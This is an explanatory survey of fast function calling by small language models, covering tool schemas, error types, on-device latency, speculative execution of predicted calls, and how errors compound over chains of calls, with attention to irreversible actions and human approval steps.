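# Fast Function Calling by Small Language Models: Reliability and Safety of Automated Tool Execution

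## What a tool call is and how a pipeline runs it

Function calling, or tool use, lets a language model operate other software. The model reads a request in ordinary language and writes a short piece of structured text that names a function and the values to run it with. A separate program reads that text and runs the function. Assistants use this to search databases, change calendars, send email and switch settings on a phone. Small language models, which fit on a phone, a laptop or one modest accelerator, can write a call in well under a second, and the software can run it before anyone checks it. How useful that speed is depends on how often the calls are right and what the wrong ones do.

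A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model uses its parameters, which are numbers set by training, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. This process does not open a calendar or send a message. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own."

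The pipeline is the software that sends requests to the model, executes its tool calls and feeds the results back. Before the model can write a useful call, the pipeline has to put a machine-readable description of each function, called a tool schema, into the prompt. In the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting applications to tools, a schema has a name, a plain-language description and a list of the arguments with their types, plus some optional fields.

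### One request from start to finish

Take an assistant with access to a calendar and an email account, and the request "Move my 3 pm meeting with Dana to Friday and email her." Suppose that today is Tuesday 6 October 2026. The pipeline has to put that date in the prompt too, since the model has no clock and could not otherwise work out which day "Friday" is. It offers four tools:

| Name | Description | Arguments |
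|---|---|---|
| `find_events` | Search the user's calendar | `date`, `attendee` |
| `create_event` | Add a new event | `title`, `start`, `attendee` |
| `move_event` | Give an existing event a new start time | `event_id`, `new_start` |
| `send_email` | Send an email to a contact | `contact_id`, `subject`, `body` |

Written out in full, the third of these schemas looks like this:

```
{
  "name": "move_event",
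  "description": "Give an existing event a new start time",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "event_id":  {"type": "string"},
      "new_start": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["event_id", "new_start"]
  }
}
```

The model cannot move the meeting straight away, because `move_event` requires an identifier that the request does not contain. The right first output is a lookup:

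`find_events(date="2026-10-06", attendee="Dana")`

The exact notation varies by model. FunctionGemma, Google's very small model for function calling, puts the call between two special marker tokens. Google's *FunctionGemma formatting and best practices* also lists the marker that opens a tool result as a signal to stop generating. Without such a signal, the model could keep generating and make up the tool's result.

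Now the pipeline takes over. It recognises the text as a call and not as an answer for the user, extracts the function's name and arguments, and searches the calendar with its own code. The search returns one event: identifier `ev_481`, "Budget review", Tuesday at 15:00, attendee Dana Reyes, contact `c_17`. The pipeline appends this to the text and runs the model again. OpenAI's guide to function calling describes the same step: the application sends back the tool definitions, the original prompt, the call and its output, all together. With the identifier in front of it, the model can write the first of the two calls that change something:

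`move_event(event_id="ev_481", new_start="2026-10-09T15:00")`

The calendar software returns `moved`. On its third run the model writes:

`send_email(contact_id="c_17", subject="Our meeting is now on Friday", body="Hi Dana, I have moved our 3 pm meeting to Friday, same time.")`

The mail software returns `sent`. On its fourth run, the model writes a message to the user instead of another call: "Your meeting with Dana is now on Friday at 3 pm, and I have emailed her." The model generates this message the same way it generated the calls, so it could have reported that the email was sent even if sending had failed.

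A pipeline can avoid an extra run of the model by letting it write the calls for the move and the email together. Google describes parallel calls as ones that do not depend on each other. These two are nearly independent, but if the move fails because the Friday slot is taken, Dana will already have read that it succeeded.

### Read calls, write calls and calls that nobody can undo

`find_events` is a read call, which means it only fetches information. `move_event` and `send_email` are write calls, which change something. A second `move_event` can undo a mistaken one by putting the meeting back on Tuesday, but `send_email` is irreversible because no later call can remove the email from Dana's inbox.

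Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool's developer can attach four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating it with the same arguments is safe, and whether it reaches outside parties. If the developer gives no hints, the default for each is the riskier answer. A post by the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explains how an application might use the hints, such as by skipping the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool or showing a warning before a destructive one. The hint about repetition matters when the connection drops and the pipeline retries a call. Retrying `move_event` leaves the meeting on Friday at three, but retrying `send_email` may send Dana two emails.

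None of the four hints indicates whether an action is irreversible. The protocol contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and sending an email is additive, so a tool's developer could honestly label `send_email` as non-destructive. An application that warned only about destructive tools would then run it without a warning. A server can also falsely declare a tool read-only and delete files with it. The maintainers therefore tell developers to rely on deterministic controls for safety guarantees, such as limits on the software's network access. They also point out that a read call is not necessarily safe, because what a tool like `search_emails` can lead to depends on the other tools in the session.

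### Where a person or a program can step in

A call is unsupervised when no person sees it before it runs, even if a program checks it. In practice, "unsupervised" means different things at different stages of the loop.

The earliest opportunity comes when somebody decides which tools to offer, before the model has read anything. Google's *Full function calling sequence with FunctionGemma* warns developers against running whatever function name the model writes, and recommends a fixed list of allowed tools. In an unsupervised pipeline, somebody writes that list in advance for all requests, and nobody narrows it for individual requests.

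The most important time to check a write call is after the model generates it and before the pipeline executes it. A program can check that the function exists and that the arguments have the right type, or apply a rule such as "no email to people outside the company". A guard, which is a program or second model that inspects each proposed call, can allow the call, block it or ask the user. A person can also read a prompt such as "Move Budget review to Friday 15:00?" and press a button to approve or deny it. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human should always be able to deny a call, but it does not require a particular form of interaction, so a pipeline without such a button can still conform. Some developer tools omit this approval step by design. Anthropic offers a "tool runner" that executes tools as soon as its Claude models call them, and recommends it for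 most implementations. The runner validates types, but its basic loop does not pause for a person to approve calls. Claude is not a small model, but small models use the same loop.

After a tool call runs, a program can inspect the result before the model reads it. Without this inspection, everything the calendar returns becomes part of the next prompt, including any text a stranger wrote in an invitation.

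The log comes last. Someone who reads it an hour later can still move the meeting back but can't stop the email. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as friction and rely instead on sandboxes, closed environments that limit what the software can touch. A sandbox works well against a stray file deletion but helps less in Dana's case, because the request requires sending an email outside it.

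### Five ways to get it wrong

The same request can go wrong in at least five ways, and a check of the call against its schema catches few of them.

| Error | What happens to the meeting with Dana | What a schema check notices |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The model writes `create_event`: a second meeting appears on Friday and the Tuesday one stays | Nothing |
| Wrong argument | The new date is Friday of the following week, or the email goes to another Dana | Only values of the wrong type or format |
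| Missing call | The meeting moves and Dana hears nothing about it | Nothing, as there is no call to check |
| Needless call | The model also emails everyone else on the team | Nothing |
| Forbidden call | Dana organised the meeting, and company rules let only organisers move one | Nothing, unless somebody has written the rule into the check |

Google's documentation for FunctionGemma illustrates two of these. *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma* (Ji, 2026) discusses the choice between similar functions, where a model can pick the wrong tool. A missing call can result simply from a function description with too little detail. When asked whether it is cold in Paris, the model may fail to connect "cold" with a function that gets the current temperature, and answer that it cannot provide weather information. Google suggests adding a sentence to the description saying that the function can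 tell whether the weather is hot or cold.

Sometimes the model should make no call, either because no tool fits or because information is missing. This is called abstention. For example, if the user had written only "Move my meeting with Dana", the model should ask for the new time. A model that is bad at abstention makes needless calls or invents missing arguments. Forbidden calls, unlike the other four errors, may do exactly what the user asked. A test that compares calls only with the request would mark such calls as correct.

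### What counts as small

There is no agreed size limit for a small language model. Belcak, Heinrich, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, define a small model as one that fits onto a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one person. As of 2025, they were comfortable counting most models below 10 billion parameters as small. Sharma and Mehta (2025), in their survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, set the limit at about 12 billion and occasionally stretch it to 20 billion. The 10-billion limit is more useful for calls that run on a phone or a laptop.

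FunctionGemma, with 270 million parameters, is far below either threshold. Google released it in December 2025 as a specialised version of its Gemma 3 model of the same size. Google's *FunctionGemma model card* describes it as a base for further training, not a chat model. Such training raised its accuracy on a test of phone commands from 58% to 85%. Google's announcement, *FunctionGemma* (2025), describes two roles for it, which are also the usual ones for small models. It can work alone on the device, offline, turning "Turn on the flashlight" into a call to the operating system. Or it can handle common commands itself and route harder requests to a larger model, such as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Sharma and Mehta recommend the second arrangement as a default, with the small model trying first and the system switching to a large one if the small model's uncertainty is too high or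 its output fails validation.

The Dana request would be one of the harder ones for FunctionGemma because it requires a chain of calls, where one tool's result supplies the next one's argument. The model has to look up `ev_481` before moving it, and if it writes `move_event` first, it has to guess the identifier. Google trained FunctionGemma on single calls and on parallel, independent calls, but did not explicitly train it to chain calls or to gather details over several turns of conversation. Google expects the model to have some ability to generalise to these cases, especially after further training. Google's material is not entirely consistent on this. The guide to the full calling sequence lists chains, such as booking a flight, a hotel and a calendar entry, among the common applications of function calling, so a developer who read only that page could easily expect too much of the model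 without further training.

### The argument that small models suffice

An agent is software in which a language model carries out or directs the steps of a task. Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that small models are capable enough for most of those steps, better suited to them and cheaper. Their argument rests mostly on how narrow the steps are. An agent's prompts confine a large general model to a small part of what it can do, so a small model trained for that part should do as well. Tool calls have to follow one exact format, which a small model can learn through inexpensive fine-tuning. An agent can also mix models and reserve a large one for the steps that need it. Developers can get training data from the agent's own traffic by logging the calls, removing personal data and grouping the calls by task. They can then fine-tune a small model on each group, for which Belcak and colleagues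 suggest 10,000 to 100,000 examples. They estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper than one with 70 to 175 billion parameters.

The paper's evidence on capability is weaker than its argument about narrowness. It cites a directly relevant result, that xLAM-2-8B, a model of 8 billion parameters, outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on tool calling. But some of its other comparisons match a new small model with an older large one, such as SmolLM2 with 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier, so they don't show how wide the gap is within a generation. The paper also estimates the share of model requests in three open-source agents that a specialised small model could reliably handle: 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company; 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows; and 70% for Cradle, which operates programs through their screens. These estimates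 are judgements based on what each agent does, and the paper reports no trial that swapped in a small model and counted the failures.

Of the main objections they set out, the one they meet most often is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task, because language understanding grows with scale. They reply that studies of scaling hold the model's architecture fixed and ignore fine-tuning, that a small model can use more computation on each answer, and that agents break problems into steps too simple for broad understanding to matter. The last reply is the strongest, but it depends on who breaks the problem down. Once somebody has worked out that the call is `move_event` with `ev_481` and a date, almost any model can write it. Working out that a lookup has to come first is harder, and their own case studies leave multi-step reasoning and adaptive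 planning largely to large models.

A second objection is that specialised small models may cost more to run. A provider can keep one large shared model busy all day, while a specialised small one may sit idle between requests, and somebody has to run the extra servers. This objection applies mainly to small models on servers, since a model on the user's own phone has no shared capacity to fill. Belcak and colleagues consider the objection valid and the question open. They also concede that the industry may stay with large models because it has already invested heavily in them.

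The authors invited criticism and promised to publish it. As of January 2026, NVIDIA's correspondence page had one letter and a notice of a backlog. The letter's writer, Alexei Novikov, liked the paper but said it had missed a challenge from practitioners who now think a single large reasoning model can replace the whole orchestrated workflow. If they are right, fewer simple steps remain for a small model. Peter Belcak answered that small models can also reason within specialised tasks, and agreed that some people expect reasoning to replace such workflows. Novikov also argued in the paper's favour that many financial institutions cannot send personal data or bank secrets to an outside provider's model.

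The arguments for and against small models are about skill and cost per request. Neither side estimates the harm done by a wrong call that goes through. Sharma and Mehta, who favour small models as the default, come closer to addressing it. They reserve safety-critical judgement in unfamiliar conditions for large models, and they want a second model or a person to approve payment calls before they run.

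## Timing studies: where the time goes and how it is cut

The request about Dana's meeting takes four runs of the model and three tool calls, one after another, and the user waits for all of them. Latency is the time from a request to the finished action. Each round of the loop adds up to four parts to it. In prefill, the model reads the prompt. The whole prompt is already there, so the hardware can process many of its tokens at once. In decoding, the model writes its output one token at a time, which is slower per token because each token depends on the one before it. Then the tool runs. If the model or the tool sits on another machine, messages also have to travel there and back. Over all rounds:

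```
latency = Σ ( P / v_prefill + D / v_decoding + T_tool + T_network )
```

P is the number of prompt tokens that the model still has to read in that round, D is the number of tokens it writes, and the two speeds are in tokens per second. *ETA* (Mitra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula, but it counts the reasoning that a model writes before its call separately from the call and has no network term. A guard between the model and the tool would add its own term.

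Dividing P by a fixed speed only approximates prefill time, because part of the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. According to *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026), this estimate is accurate when that part is small, and the number of input tokens is enough to predict prefill time even when that part is large.

### One call on a phone or a small board

Needle is a function-calling model with 26 million parameters, a tenth as many as FunctionGemma. Its developer, Cactus, makes software for running models on phones and wearables. In the developer's announcement, *Needle*, Ndubuaku claims speeds of 6,000 tokens a second in prefill and 1,200 in decoding on "consumer devices". Cactus' model card, also titled *Needle*, repeats both speeds for the company's own engine. Neither page names a device or gives a maximum prompt length, so the calculations below rest on a vendor's claim.

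Suppose the prompt has 3,000 tokens, most of them tool schemas, and the call has 30. Prefill at 6,000 tokens per second takes 0.5 seconds, and decoding at 1,200 tokens per second takes 0.025 seconds, so the model spends nearly all of its time reading the tool list. Doubling the decoding speed would save about 0.01 seconds, while halving the prompt would save 0.25 seconds. At these speeds, prefill takes longer than decoding whenever the prompt is more than five times as long as the output.

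Other published speeds are reported for a named device. Zheng, Ferev and Law (2026), in *On-Device Function Calling in Google AI Edge Gallery*, timed FunctionGemma on the processor of a Pixel 7 Pro phone. Cactus' *Needle 3* gives a range of speeds for a newer family of models, with 29 to 121 million parameters, on the Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. Raspberry Pi reports speeds for Google's general-purpose Gemma 4 E2B on the same board. Cactus also lists speeds for the 350-million-parameter and 1.2-billion-parameter versions of Liquid AI's LFM. The last two columns below apply these speeds to the same prompt and call.

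| Model and device | Prefill, tokens/s | Decoding, tokens/s | 3,000-token prompt | 30-token call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle (26M), device not named | 6,000 | 1,200 | 0.5 s | 0.03 s |
| Needle 3 (29–121M), Raspberry Pi 5 | 1,000–10,000 | 400–4,000 | 0.3–3 s | 0.01–0.08 s |
| FunctionGemma (270M), Pixel 7 Pro | 1,916 | 142 | 1.6 s | 0.2 s |
| LFM2.5 (350M), iPhone 17 Pro | 797 | 140 | 3.8 s | 0.2 s |
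| LFM2.5 (350M), Raspberry Pi 5 | 200 | 30 | 15 s | 1 s |
| LFM (1.2B), iPhone 17 Pro | 327 | 48 | 9.2 s | 0.6 s |
| LFM (1.2B), Raspberry Pi 5 | 69 | 11 | 43 s | 2.7 s |
| Gemma 4 E2B, Raspberry Pi 5 | 99 | 9 | 30 s | 3.3 s |

All of these figures come from companies with an interest in the results. Cactus measured the LFM models on prompts of about 1,000 tokens, so a real 3,000-token prompt would probably take somewhat longer than the times in the table. *Agent Memory Below the Prompt* (2026) applies usability researcher Jakob Nielsen's thresholds to such waits, where a tenth of a second feels instantaneous, one second is acceptable, and after ten seconds people give up. With a long tool list, only Needle and the faster versions of Needle 3 take less than a second. FunctionGemma would also take less than a second with a 300-token prompt, at about 0.4 seconds.

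### Smaller models and shorter prompts

A smaller model does less computation per token, which raises both speeds. On the Raspberry Pi, LFM2.5 with 350 million parameters reads almost three times as fast as the version with 1.2 billion. The larger Gemma 4 E2B reads faster than the 1.2-billion LFM2.5 on the same board, but probably because the two benchmarks used different software to run the models. Quantization, which stores the parameters with fewer bits, also makes a model faster but may reduce its accuracy. Ndubuaku reports that Needle, a smaller model, beats FunctionGemma and several models of 350 to 600 million parameters on single calls, but says that those models have more scope and are better in conversation.

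The other way to shorten prefill is to show the model fewer tools. Cactus' *Needle 2* has a built-in search step that picks five tools from a large catalogue for each turn, and the model sees only those. If a schema takes 60 tokens, fifty tools fill the 3,000-token prompt and five tools take 300. At the speeds claimed for the first Needle, that would cut prefill from 0.5 to 0.05 seconds. But Needle 2 also restricts the output to the five selected tools, so if the search misses `move_event`, the model can't call it. Cactus recommends a small toolset for Needle 3 as well, to improve accuracy, since each extra tool is another the model could pick by mistake.

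### Reading the tool list once

During prefill, the model computes a set of numbers for each token and reuses them when it processes later tokens. The pipeline can keep these numbers in memory, in a key-value cache, so the model has to process only the new tokens on the next run.

This matters a great deal in a loop. Take the Dana request with a prompt of 3,000 tokens, and assume that each call and its result add 100 tokens. Without a cache, the four runs read 3,000, 3,100, 3,200 and 3,300 tokens, or 12,600 altogether. At FunctionGemma's speed on the Pixel that takes 6.6 seconds. With a cache the model reads 3,300 tokens in total, which takes 1.7 seconds. Writing four outputs of 30 tokens adds 0.8 seconds in both cases. If the pipeline reads the tool list before the user even speaks, only some 350 tokens remain and the model's share of the wait falls to about one second. (This concerns time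 only. Google did not train FunctionGemma to chain calls.)

*AgentServe* (2026) describes the same pattern for Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on a single graphics card. An agent's session starts with one long read of the system prompt and tool descriptions, then alternates between short reads of tool results and very short outputs. When several agents share the card, one agent's long initial read can delay the others' short outputs.

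A cache can also be saved to disk so that it survives a restart. In *Agent Memory Below the Prompt*, a Gemma 3 model takes 15.7 seconds to read a prompt of about 4,000 tokens from scratch and 0.577 seconds to reload the saved cache. Without the saved cache, reading the prompt takes 94% of the total time for a 50-token output. *LOCAL* (2026), a system in which several agents hand work to each other on one device, reads shared text in the background before the next agent needs it. This lowered the average wait for the first token from 0.711 to 0.441 seconds, and the wait that only one turn in a hundred exceeds from 2.042 to 1.595 seconds. It also used 5.2 more seconds of graphics processor time over the whole run.

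The stored numbers are valid only while everything before them in the prompt stays the same. The date should therefore come after the tool list, or the model has to read the whole list again whenever the date changes. Picking five new tools for each request shortens the prompt but invalidates the stored numbers, so the two methods partly work against each other. Updating the model's parameters also invalidates them. *LOCAL* keeps training its model while people use it, and recomputes the stored numbers for up to eight frequently used prompts after each update. This cut the average time for the first read after an update from 1.064 to 0.789 seconds.

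### Fewer rounds, and less reasoning in each

Parallel calls save a round, as when Needle 3 turns "Dim the bedroom and lock up" into two calls in one output. The pipeline can also run the two tools at the same time, so that the wait is only as long as the slower tool takes. Two lookups that take one and two seconds then finish in two seconds instead of three.

The possible gain from such overlap depends on the share of a pipeline's time spent on tools, and published shares vary widely. *SPORK* (2026) measured 16% on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service in which each tool took at least 2 seconds; 19% on GAIA, whose questions require web searches; and 37% on BrowseComp, whose questions require long searches for obscure facts. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) found between 13% and 48%, depending on the task and agent program. Mitra and colleagues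 found only 4.1% on τ²-bench when they ran Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode, which writes out long reasoning before each call.

Overlapping tool calls with other work can make a task run at most 1 / (1 − *f*) times as fast, where *f* is the share of the task's time spent on tools. That limit is 1.043 times for a share of 4.1% and about 1.6 times for BrowseComp's 37%. *SPORK* and *ETA* reported shares of 16% and 4.1% respectively, even though they used the same benchmark with the same 2-second minimum. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in how long the models took to generate text.

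Mitra and colleagues therefore cut the reasoning short. Early in each turn, a copy of the model's state predicts the call, and the pipeline starts running it. In their tests, 38.9% of all time went into reasoning that the model wrote after the result of the right call had already arrived. Their method checks about every 50 tokens which call the model would make if it stopped now. The pipeline ends the reasoning once three checks in a row give the same call, that call matches the one started early, and its result has arrived. A separate test must also show that the model is likely to make a call at all, because a check that forces the model to name a tool can return a confident answer even when the model should reply to the user instead.

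Combining overlap with shorter reasoning cut total time on 155 airline and retail tasks from 31,505 to 23,743 seconds, a 1.33-fold speedup. Overlap alone took 32,495 seconds, no faster than running everything in sequence. The combined speedup was 1.26-fold on 40 telecom tasks and 1.13-fold on 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Call quality did not measurably decline, although the model made only about half of the expected calls either way.

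These figures describe a 32-billion-parameter model that writes hundreds of tokens per turn. A small model that writes a 30-token call without reasoning has no such long output to cut. At Needle's claimed speeds, a tool that takes one second would account for about two thirds of the total time.

*DroidPrefill*, a system for operating a phone through its screen, also avoids most decoding. Phone chips with a neural processing unit are much faster at prefill than at decoding, so the system gets the choice of action directly from the model at the end of prefill. It generates a short additional output only when the choice is uncertain, and free text only when the action needs it. *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs* (2026) reports up to 85.0% less time per step on commercial smartphones, with part of the gain coming from keeping the prompt within a fixed length.

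### Speculative execution step by step

Speculative execution starts a predicted call before anything has confirmed it, and keeps the result only if the prediction was right. Processors have used the idea for decades to run instructions early. In an agent, a fast small model usually makes the predictions while a slower large one decides what really happens. With a large model in charge of the Dana request, one round goes like this:

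1. **Predict.** While the large model is still working, the small one predicts that the next call will be `find_events(date="2026-10-06", attendee="Dana")`.
2. **Run in isolation.** The pipeline runs the predicted call and keeps the result out of the large model's prompt. If the call would change something, it runs on a copy of the calendar.
3. **Compare.** The large model finishes its own call, and the pipeline compares the function name and every argument with the prediction.
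4. **Keep or discard.** If they match, the search result goes into the prompt at once. If they differ, the pipeline throws the result away and runs the large model's call as usual.

A wrong prediction wastes some computation, but the user never sees it. The small model's accuracy therefore affects only speed, so a small model can do this job even if it makes some mistakes.

Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, work the method out for agents in general. Their fast model predicts the response to the step in progress, the pipeline derives the next call from that, launches it, and files the pending result under the function's name and arguments. For long tasks they derive the share of time saved:

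```
time saved = p / (1 + p) × α / (α + β)
```

Here *p* is the probability that the predicted call is right, and α and β are the rates at which the fast model and the real step finish. Even a perfect, instant predictor can only halve the total time, because after a correct prediction the algorithm uses the stored result and makes no new prediction during that step, so at best it runs the steps in pairs. With *p* = 0.55 and a predictor four times as fast as the real step, the formula gives a time saving of 28%. In tests on chess, online shopping and web search, Ye and colleagues predicted up to 55% of next actions correctly and saved up to 20% of the time. The pipeline can also launch several predictions at once. Three independent predictions that are each right 30% of the time include the right call in 66% of cases, but the pipeline runs three calls and uses at most one.

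In *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (Liu, Kundu and Beerel, 2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, drafts several calls ahead of the main model, Qwen3.5-27B, and runs them on a copy of the environment. Liu and colleagues first collect sequences of calls that recur in past successful runs. If the large model's next call matches the first drafted call and the draft follows one of these sequences, the pipeline accepts the rest of the sequence without the large model checking it. The comparison in step 3 therefore covers only the first drafted call.

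Liu and colleagues decide which sequences to trust using a cautious estimate of how often the small model reproduces each one. The estimate is a low quantile of a Beta distribution, which lowers the estimate when the sample is small. With the 5% quantile, for example, nine correct drafts out of ten give an estimate of about 0.64, and ninety out of a hundred give about 0.84.

| | Large model alone | Each call confirmed | Sequences accepted |
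|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Telecom subset, seconds per task | 27.60 | 25.03 | 22.47 |
| Tasks correct | 99.52% | 99.47% | 99.52% |
| AppWorld, seconds per task | 355.7 | 212.1 | 195.9 |
| Tasks completed | 70 of 168 | 70 of 168 | 68 of 168 |

Accepting whole sequences took 18.59% less time than the large model alone on the telecom tasks and 44.9% less on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. Having the large model confirm every call kept most of the AppWorld time saving and lost no tasks. Accepting whole sequences lost two of the 168 tasks, which could be due to chance or to the unchecked steps, and a single comparison isn't enough to determine which. The faster versions also used three graphics processors, while the large model alone used one.

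Long drafts are also less likely to be correct. In *AOSPEC*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,921 recorded runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Predicted chains matched the real ones in 20.9% of cases when they were one call long, 2.4% at three calls and 1.2% at five. They also found that 17% of the calls took up 97% of the tool time, so correctly predicting only these slow calls would save nearly all the time that prediction can save.

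The AOSpec system concentrates on slow calls. It predicts one slow call some steps ahead and runs it in an isolated copy of the environment, without having to predict the steps in between. The pipeline uses the result only if the predicted call matches the actual one and the real environment is still in the state the copy started from. The state check is needed because a search for a free slot on Friday, for example, returns the wrong answer if another meeting has taken the slot since the copy was made. AOSpec also predicts the outputs of slow tools so that the main model can continue before the real output arrives. It discards that work unless the predicted output matches the real one byte for byte.

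The saving averaged 11.8% at 50 tokens a second and 32.5% at 1,000, which is close to the speed claimed for Needle. As the model writes faster, tools take up a larger share of the remaining time. Chen and colleagues calculated these savings by replaying recorded runs at assumed speeds, so they have not shown them for live agents.

### Wrong guesses and irreversible calls

If the small model guesses the wrong date for `find_events`, the pipeline searches the wrong day and discards the result, leaving the calendar unchanged. Even so, a guessed search on an outside service may cost money or reveal something about the user that the confirmed call would not have. A wrongly guessed `send_email` does lasting harm because the pipeline can discard the result but cannot unsend the email.

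Speculative execution is therefore safe only where the pipeline can contain or reverse a wrong call. Ye and colleagues limit it to such cases, for instance by working on a copy or refunding a mistaken order. In AppWorld, Liu and colleagues use a hand-written list of function names to reject irreversible calls, and they also reject unknown functions. AOSpec leaves out effects it cannot isolate.

*SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) speeds up function calling by reusing each user's past calls. Because users repeat themselves, the system finds the user's most similar past request and offers the old call as a draft. The model checks the draft in one pass, keeps the tokens before the first mistake and writes the rest itself. The finished call is the same as it would be without a draft, and on four benchmarks the models produced it 1.18 to 1.74 times as fast. These models had 31 to 120 billion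 parameters, so the speedups may not carry over to small ones. Each user has a separate memory. When Song and colleagues tried a shared one, between 14% and 68% of a user's drafts came from other users' histories.

Drafting a call to write it faster adds no risk, because the model checks the draft before the call is final. The risk arises when the pipeline also runs the draft before that check. Song and colleagues give every tool a flag that marks whether it is safe to run early. Read calls qualify, and so do changes that the pipeline can hold back or compensate for. The system still drafts irreversible calls, but the pipeline waits for the model to confirm them before running them. Song and colleagues treat safety to run early separately from safety to repeat. Deleting a file twice has the same effect as deleting it once, so the call is safe to repeat, but running it early is unsafe because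 the draft may name the wrong file.

The simulation comparing this rule with others used streams of 400 calls, with 14 irreversible tools and 7 safe ones. Each draft repeated the user's last call to the same tool, so it was wrong whenever the user now meant a different object. The figures are averages per stream, and the middle column is calculated from their totals.

| When the pipeline runs a draft early | Wrong irreversible calls | Right irreversible calls run early | Safe calls run early |
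|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 124 | 41 | 214 |
| Irreversible calls only if similarity exceeds 0.7 | 40 | 30 | 214 |
| Never for irreversible calls | 0 | 0 | 214 |

The third rule causes zero accidents by design, as Song and colleagues point out, because it never runs an irreversible draft early. In the simulation, about 41 correct calls per stream lose their head start as a result, though each waits no longer than it would in a pipeline without speculation. Three quarters of the irreversible drafts were wrong because of how the streams were built. With better drafts, the first two rules would cause fewer accidents, and the third would delay more correct calls.

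The threshold in the second row let through more wrong irreversible calls than right ones. It is applied to the similarity between the new request and an old one, and two almost identical requests can need different calls. For example, "Pay invoice 4471" and "Pay invoice 4477" differ by one digit. In replays of requests from the Berkeley leaderboard, wrong drafts reached a similarity of up to 0.9995 on a scale that ends at 1. A threshold of 0.9 would still have run 33% to 60% of the wrong drafts. Some threshold would stop all of them, but it differs from one stream of requests to the next, and nobody knows it in advance.

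The rule depends on correct flags. The Model Context Protocol has no such hint, so somebody has to add the flag for every tool. A yes-or-no flag is also too coarse for some tools, such as a payment tool that is safe to start early only if the request includes a key that prevents a second charge. Song and colleagues suggest deciding such cases call by call. The confirmation shows only that the model wrote the same call as the draft, so if both name the wrong Dana, the email still goes out.

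## Calculations: how errors add up over a chain of calls

When calls are faster, a pipeline can make more of them per second, and each one is another chance for an error. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of how often a whole chain succeeds.

### The product rule

Suppose a task needs *n* calls, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, whatever happened before. The first call is right in a share *p* of runs. The second is right in a share *p* of those, which leaves *p* × *p*, and so on:

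```
P(all n calls right) = p × p × ... × p = p^n
```

If each call succeeds 85% of the time, all five calls in a chain succeed in 44% of runs. For a ten-call chain to succeed 95% of the time, each call needs a success rate of 0.95^(1/10), or 99.5%. When errors are rare, their rates roughly add, so a chain of ten calls with a 0.5% error rate each fails about 5% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same rule to show that a chain can reach ln(*s*) / ln(*p*) calls before its success rate falls to *s*, where *p* is the accuracy of each call. For a success rate of 50%, that is about 13 calls at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points on a benchmark of single calls, but it makes the chain ten times as long. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent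 and that the model never corrects one.

### A model of latency, reliability and cost

Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, a paper of May 2026, combine the product rule with time and money. They describe each step by three formulas:

```
latency      T = τ + X / v_reasoning + L / v_output
reliability  ρ = (1 − e^(−αX)) × (1 − e^(−βL))
user's cost  C = price per token × L
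```

X is the number of reasoning tokens, L is the number of output tokens, and τ is the network and scheduling delay. α and β set how quickly extra tokens improve the result. The provider's computing cost grows with X + L. For a sequence of calls, the total latency is the sum of the individual latencies, and the overall reliability is the product of the individual reliabilities.

Yang and Zhu then hold the reasoning fixed and ask how to divide a limited number of output tokens among the steps. Under the best division, one more token would raise the logarithm of reliability by the same amount at any step. Their example divides 12,000 tokens among five steps, with β between 0.0005 and 0.003. By their formula, the step that improves most slowly should get about 4,200 tokens and the one that improves fastest about 1,300. If we leave out the reasoning factor, the chain would succeed 74% of the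 time with this division, compared with 61% with equal shares.

Yang and Zhu derived these results from assumed curves and independent failures, without fitting any of it to measured data. The curves are also a poor match for tool calls. With no reasoning tokens the formula gives a reliability of zero, although many small models write correct calls without reasoning, and making a correct 30-token call longer does not improve it. The latency formula has no term for reading the prompt, which took most of the time in the phone examples above. The feedback loop also leaves out repair. It requires every step to be right in every round, so an extra round of checking can only lower reliability.

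### When errors are not independent

If calls are 85% accurate on average, a chain of five succeeds between 25% and 85% of the time, depending on how the errors are spread across runs. The rate is 85% if all the errors fall in the same few hard requests. It drops to 25% if no two errors fall in the same run, because five times 15%, or 75%, of runs then fail. The product rule gives 44%.

Low scores on long tasks are therefore weak evidence for the rule. *Less Is More* (2026) tested tool-using agents on questions about program code. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen matched the expected result in 25.0% of trials, compared with 58.3% with a different method. The paper notes that its average of 4.8 steps, each with a 90% chance of success, would give roughly 59% success overall. This fits the gap, but the paper acknowledges that the experiment did not isolate compounding as the cause.

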